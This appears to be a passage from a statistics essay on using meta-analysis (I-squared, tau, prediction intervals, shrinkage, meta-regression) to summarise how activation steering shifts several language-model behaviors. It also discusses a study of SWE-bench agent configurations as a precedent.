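Halving the standard errors raises I-squared to 96% but barely changes tau, which rises slightly because noise can now explain less of the same observed spread. In the last column, I-squared is the same as in the original, although the behaviors differ by only a tenth as much and steering has little effect on any of them.

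In *Basics of meta-analysis*, Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe an intervention with an average effect of 50 points. Its usefulness depends on whether the effect varies from 40 to 60 points across populations or from 10 to 90. I-squared does not measure this range, though many readers believe it does.

Labels such as "moderate" and "considerable" heterogeneity add to the confusion. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* points out that the Cochrane Handbook's ranges for these labels overlap, so a value of 80% falls in two of them, and that the people who developed I-squared never meant them as decision rules. The labels suit steering even less well than medicine, because a steering team can often run thousands of prompts easily, and with enough prompts even trivial differences between behaviors produce an I-squared above 90%. Tau and the prediction interval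 are the figures to report when the question is how much behaviors differ.

Some of tau may be an artifact of polarized prompts. In the earlier example, every prompt shifted by 2 in log-odds, but the two behaviors' overall shifts were 2 and 0.93. These overall shifts give a tau estimate of about 0.76, when the true value is zero. Averaging the per-prompt shifts avoids this problem, which Campbell and Jansen described in medical meta-analysis.

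### The average and the prediction interval

The average of 0.70 treats differences between behaviors as noise. A random-effects model instead assumes that each behavior has its own true shift, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is tau. Its weights include both sources of variation:

wᵢ* = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²)

Because tau is larger than most of the standard errors, the new weights are nearly equal. Refusal's share of the total weight rises from 4% to 12%. The random-effects mean is 0.82, with a standard error of 0.28. The usual 95% confidence interval is 0.27 to 1.37.

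That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of effects. If the team tested hundreds of behaviors, it could estimate the average very precisely even if steering worked very well on some behaviors and had the opposite effect on others. Deeks and colleagues call it inappropriate to present the average and its confidence interval as a sufficient summary, though they say this often happens.

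The usual interval is also too narrow with so few behaviors, because it treats tau as known. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment gives a wider interval, from 0.02 to 1.62.

The prediction interval is the range in which the true shift for a new, similar behavior is expected to fall. It combines tau with the uncertainty about the average:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of behaviors shrinks. With k − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, which gives

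0.82 ± 3.18 × √(0.314 + 0.079) = −1.2 to 2.8

For a behavior that starts at 50%, the average shift of 0.82 would lower the rate to 31%. The rate would fall to 6% at the favorable end of the prediction interval and rise to 77% at the unfavorable end. By the same formula, there is about a 14% chance that steering would push the new behavior the wrong way. The fact that steering works on average is therefore a poor reason to skip testing it on a new behavior.

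Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives −0.9 to 2.6. RevMan, Cochrane's software, uses a normal multiplier of 1.96 if the user chooses the simple confidence interval, and that gives −0.4 to 2.0. A report should state which multiplier it used, because the narrower interval makes serious backfiring look much less likely.

None of these choices removes the main source of uncertainty, which is that tau is estimated from only five behaviors. A standard method, the Q-profile, gives a 95% interval for tau of 0.27 to 1.8. A 95% prediction interval is designed to cover 95% of true effects on average over many meta-analyses, but a single interval based on five behaviors could cover nearly all of the true effects or far fewer than 95%.

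### Shrinking noisy behaviors before ranking them

Refusal has the second-largest shift in the table but the largest standard error. Extreme results from small tests tend to be partly due to luck, just as the best of 20 steering settings tends to look better than it is. If a team ranks many behaviors by measured effect, those tested with few prompts will be overrepresented at the top and bottom.

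Shrinkage reduces this problem by moving each estimate toward the random-effects mean, with noisier estimates moving further:

shrunken shift = mean + B × (measured shift − mean)

B = τ² / (τ² + SEᵢ²)

B is the share of its distance from the mean that a behavior keeps.

| Behavior | Measured shift | Share of distance kept | Shrunken shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | 1.60 | 83% | 1.47 |
| Needless refusal | 1.45 | 49% | 1.13 |
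| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 88% | 0.85 |
| Hallucination | 0.40 | 89% | 0.45 |
| Power-seeking | 0.10 | 87% | 0.20 |

Shrinkage doesn't change the order here, but it moves refusal from close behind myopia to well behind it. If the team had measured refusal at 1.80, it would have ranked first before shrinkage. After shrinkage, with tau and the mean recalculated, it would have been 1.35, behind myopia's 1.49.

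Even a ranking of shrunken estimates needs a measure of uncertainty. The team can draw a plausible true shift for each behavior, rank the draws, and repeat this thousands of times. Refusal's true shift has about a 23% chance of being larger than myopia's and a 27% chance of being smaller than sycophancy's. The chance that myopia's true shift ranks first is roughly 75%, and the chance that power-seeking's ranks last is roughly 80%. These figures treat tau as exactly 0.56, so the real uncertainty is greater. A chart of each behavior's chance of holding each rank would represent the results more accurately than a numbered list.

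Shrinkage assumes that the team had no reason to expect any particular behavior to respond better than the others. If two of the five tests used yes/no questions and three used free text, it might make more sense to shrink each behavior toward the average for its format, though groups that small would give poor averages. The bell curve is also an assumption, and Deeks and colleagues note that it is hard to check. If some behaviors respond to steering and others don't, the overall mean of 0.82 may describe neither kind, and moving a noisy estimate toward it could make the estimate worse.

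### Does the baseline explain the differences?

Having found that effects vary, a team will want to know why. Baselines are an obvious candidate. The natural approach is to plot each behavior's shift against its baseline log-odds and fit a line, a simple form of meta-regression. This is biased, because the measured baseline appears on both sides:

shift in the intended direction = baseline log-odds − steered log-odds

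If the unsteered model happens to show a behavior unusually often in the test, the measured baseline and shift will both be too large. Behaviors with high measured baselines will therefore seem easier to suppress, even if the vector works equally well on all of them. The statisticians Stephen Sharp and Simon Thompson studied this problem in medical trials.

The size of the false slope is easy to calculate if all behaviors have the same true shift and each condition uses fresh prompts. Let s² be the variance of the true baselines and e² the variance of the error in measuring them. Then

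false slope = e² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the team tests each behavior on 50 prompts and the baselines are near 50%. The error variance is then 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08. If the true baselines have a variance of 0.16, which puts most of them between about 31% and 69%, the false slope is 0.08/0.24, or one third. A behavior with a measured baseline of 60% would appear to shift 0.27 further than one at 40%, even if their true shifts were the same.

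The false slope shrinks when the baselines are further apart or the tests are larger. With 200 prompts per behavior, it would be 0.11. Running the same prompts with and without steering also helps, because an unusually provocative set raises both rates, so its effect partly cancels out. If the errors in the two conditions are correlated at 0.5, the false slope is halved.

#### Removing the false slope

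When the error variance is known, the team can subtract it. With V for the variance of the measured baselines and b for the fitted slope, the correction for separate prompts is

corrected slope = (b × V − e²) / (V − e²)

In the example, this gives (0.33 × 0.24 − 0.08)/0.16, which is zero, the correct value. The joint model of baseline and steered log-odds described earlier is a fuller remedy, provided it also includes the sampling error in each. It also gives the uncertainty in the corrected slope, which matters because the subtraction can produce wildly inaccurate estimates when V is barely larger than e².

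A team can also use half the prompts to measure the baseline and the other half to measure the shift. The two measurements then no longer share the same error, so the false slope disappears. But each baseline is noisier, which flattens any real slope. In the example, measuring the baseline with 25 prompts doubles the error variance to 0.16, and the fitted slope would be half the true one. Extra unsteered runs on new prompts can reduce this flattening with little compute.

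A slope that remains after correcting for measurement error is still hard to interpret, because steering may have a floor. If steering brought every behavior down to 25%, each drop would equal the baseline minus 25 points, so drops and baselines would correlate perfectly even without measurement error. A L'Abbé plot can show such patterns. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the plot puts the untreated risk on the horizontal axis and the treated risk on the vertical axis, so points on the diagonal show no effect. For steering, a common floor would appear as a horizontal line, a constant relative reduction as a straight line through the origin, and a constant log-odds shift as a curve from the bottom-left corner to the top-right.

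Five behaviors are too few to tell these patterns apart. Deeks and colleagues say that even most Cochrane reviews don't include enough studies to reliably investigate why effects vary.

### Objections to pooling behaviors

The most basic objection to averaging effects across behaviors is that sycophancy, refusal and myopia are different outcomes, so their average effect is meaningless. Medical reviewers usually combine trials of one treatment for similar conditions. The Cochrane chapter opens with a section headed "Do not start here!", which warns that meta-analysis can seriously mislead when researchers haven't first decided what question they are asking.

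The objection is strong against using the mean as a measure of benefit. A mean shift of 0.82 across five behaviors doesn't measure how much harm steering prevented, because the behaviors aren't equally harmful and their baselines differ. The objection is weaker against tau and the prediction interval, which describe how much the shift varies across behaviors. That information is useful to someone deciding whether to try steering on an untested fault, but they still have to assume that log-odds shifts are comparable across behaviors, and meta-analysis provides no evidence for that.

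#### Too few behaviors

With two behaviors, the adjusted confidence interval uses a multiplier of 12.7, and Deeks and colleagues say it is often too wide. The simple interval is very likely too narrow. For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues advise comparing the results of different methods, and they encourage prediction intervals only with about five or more studies. A steering team with three behaviors would do better to list the three effects with their intervals.

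Quadrupling the prompts in the example left the prediction interval about as wide as before. Testing 20 behaviors instead, with the same mean, tau and typical precision, would narrow the interval from [−1.2, 2.8] to about [−0.4, 2.0]. Once each effect is reasonably precise, a team with a fixed budget that wants to generalize should therefore spend it on additional behaviors.

#### Behaviors chosen by hand

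Researchers choose behaviors that interest them, have ready-made datasets, or responded to steering in earlier papers, rather than sampling at random from all possible behaviors. This makes the prediction interval hard to interpret, because it is unclear what counts as a "similar" behavior.

One reply is to use these summaries only to describe the included studies. Deeks and colleagues suggest that the prediction interval is more useful as a summary of the spread among those studies than as a forecast. They also note that some statisticians interpret the first kind of weighted average (0.70 in the example) as a description of the included studies, without assuming that all have the same effect. For steering, a plain average (0.88 in the example) may be preferable, since the number of prompts in a test doesn't reflect how important the behavior is.

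A team could also make the selection less arbitrary by committing in advance to steering every behavior in a published benchmark and reporting all the results. Selection distorts the average most when researchers report a small test only if it gave a large effect. The random-effects model would then increase the distortion, because it gives small tests more weight than the fixed-effect average does.

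The team should also repeat the analysis leaving out each behavior in turn. Without myopia, the mean falls from 0.82 to 0.56 and tau from 0.56 to 0.35, so much of both results depends on including that one behavior. This doesn't justify dropping myopia, because excluding a behavior based on its result would also introduce bias.

#### A shared model, shared prompts and a shared judge

Separate medical trials have different patients and staff, but five steering effects may come from one model, one judge and overlapping prompts, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose the judge's leniency toward steered replies inflates all five shifts by about the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the mean rises from 0.28 to 0.35, and measuring more behaviors wouldn't reduce the part that comes from the judge. Tau hardly changes, because raising every shift equally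 doesn't affect the differences between them.

Sharing a model also limits what the prediction interval can predict. Results from one Llama model can suggest what would happen to a new behavior in that model, but not in a Qwen model. Testing the five behaviors in four models gives 20 effects, and it would be a mistake to enter them as 20 independent studies. A multilevel model can separate the variation instead:

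shift = overall mean + behavior + model + behavior-by-model + sampling error

Each term except the overall mean has its own standard deviation. If this is large for the behavior term and small for the behavior-by-model term, the same behaviors are easy to steer in every model, as Tan and colleagues found for their two chat models. If the reverse is true, a ranking of behaviors in one model is of little use for predicting the ranking in another. Four models give an imprecise estimate of the model term's standard deviation, for the same reason that five behaviors give an imprecise estimate of tau.

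### A precedent from software agents

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI programming agents on a large scale in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*. They collected 64,380 attempts to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and workflow. The researchers wanted to know whether patterns that predict success in one configuration, such as making few errors, also predict it in others.

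They treated each configuration as a study. For 13 numerical features of an attempt, such as its length, they computed a rank correlation between the feature and success, from −1 to 1, with positive values meaning that lower values of the feature went with success. They required at least 20 attempts per configuration, including five successes and five failures, which left 119 configurations. They then calculated Q and I-squared and counted how many configurations had positive and negative effects. The table gives three of the features:

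| Feature | Average effect | Positive / negative | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.320 | 111 / 4 | 91% |
| Error rate | 0.006 | 47 / 48 | 69% |
| Cascade rate (errors soon followed by more errors) | 0.046 | 76 / 13 | 45% |

The number of turns has a much higher I-squared than the error rate, yet shorter attempts were associated with success almost everywhere, while the effect of errors had no consistent direction. Ranking the features by I-squared alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the number of turns is the less transferable predictor. Steering studies could also benefit from reporting the number of effects in each direction alongside I-squared.

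A balanced split in the counts does not by itself show that a signal plays opposite roles in different configurations, though Ma and colleagues call it direct evidence of this. If the error rate had no effect in any configuration, sampling error would also produce a split of about 47 to 48. The evidence for real disagreement comes from Q and I-squared, which show more variation than sampling error would produce.

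The study's tables don't include tau, but a rough estimate is possible. If a typical configuration has 500 attempts, half of them successful, the standard error of its correlation is about 0.05. The error rate's I-squared of 69% then implies a tau of about 0.08, so most true effects would lie between −0.15 and 0.16. For the number of turns, tau is about 0.17, and most effects would lie between roughly zero and 0.65. The error rate's correlation seems to change sign between configurations, but the error rate is a weak predictor in nearly all of them. The study's labels don't show this because they depend on I-squared, with "universal" meaning below 25% and "configuration-specific" meaning 75% or higher.

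Ma and colleagues also tried to explain the variation with meta-regression. For the number of turns, the framework accounted for 64% of the variance in true effects and the language model family for 10%. With 43 frameworks and only 119 configurations, some of that 64% was bound to be overfitting, so they shuffled the framework labels at random 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. Across the 13 features, random labels accounted for 33% of the variance on average and 45% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. The real labels did better than chance for only seven features. For the error rate, the framework appeared to account for 36% of the variance, no more than random labels could produce.

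The same check would be valuable for steering. If a team sorts 20 behaviors into eight categories, even arbitrary categories will seem to explain much of the variation in steering effects.

The objections to pooling behaviors also apply here. The configurations weren't a random sample, because developers submit their best ones to a public leaderboard. The configurations attempted problems from the same benchmark, so their errors aren't fully independent. Most frameworks appeared with only one family of language models, so the effects of the framework and the model family are hard to separate. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared frameworks while holding the model fixed, using three models that each appeared in six to eight frameworks. They also compared 33 models within a single framework. They present the results as associations, not as proof that a framework changes what a signal means.

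Steering experiments already cover enough behaviors for a meta-analysis. Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, Braun and colleagues 36, and Bas and Novak 50 behaviors. With 40 behaviors, each with a precisely measured effect, the 95% interval for tau would run from about 18% below the estimate to 28% above it, compared with the sevenfold range in the five-behavior example. The analysis would need a standard error for each behavior's effect, and it could test whether baseline, answer format and vector length explain the differences between effects. Steering researchers can also run every behavior in every model, an advantage over Ma and colleagues, who relied on the combinations that developers happened to submit.
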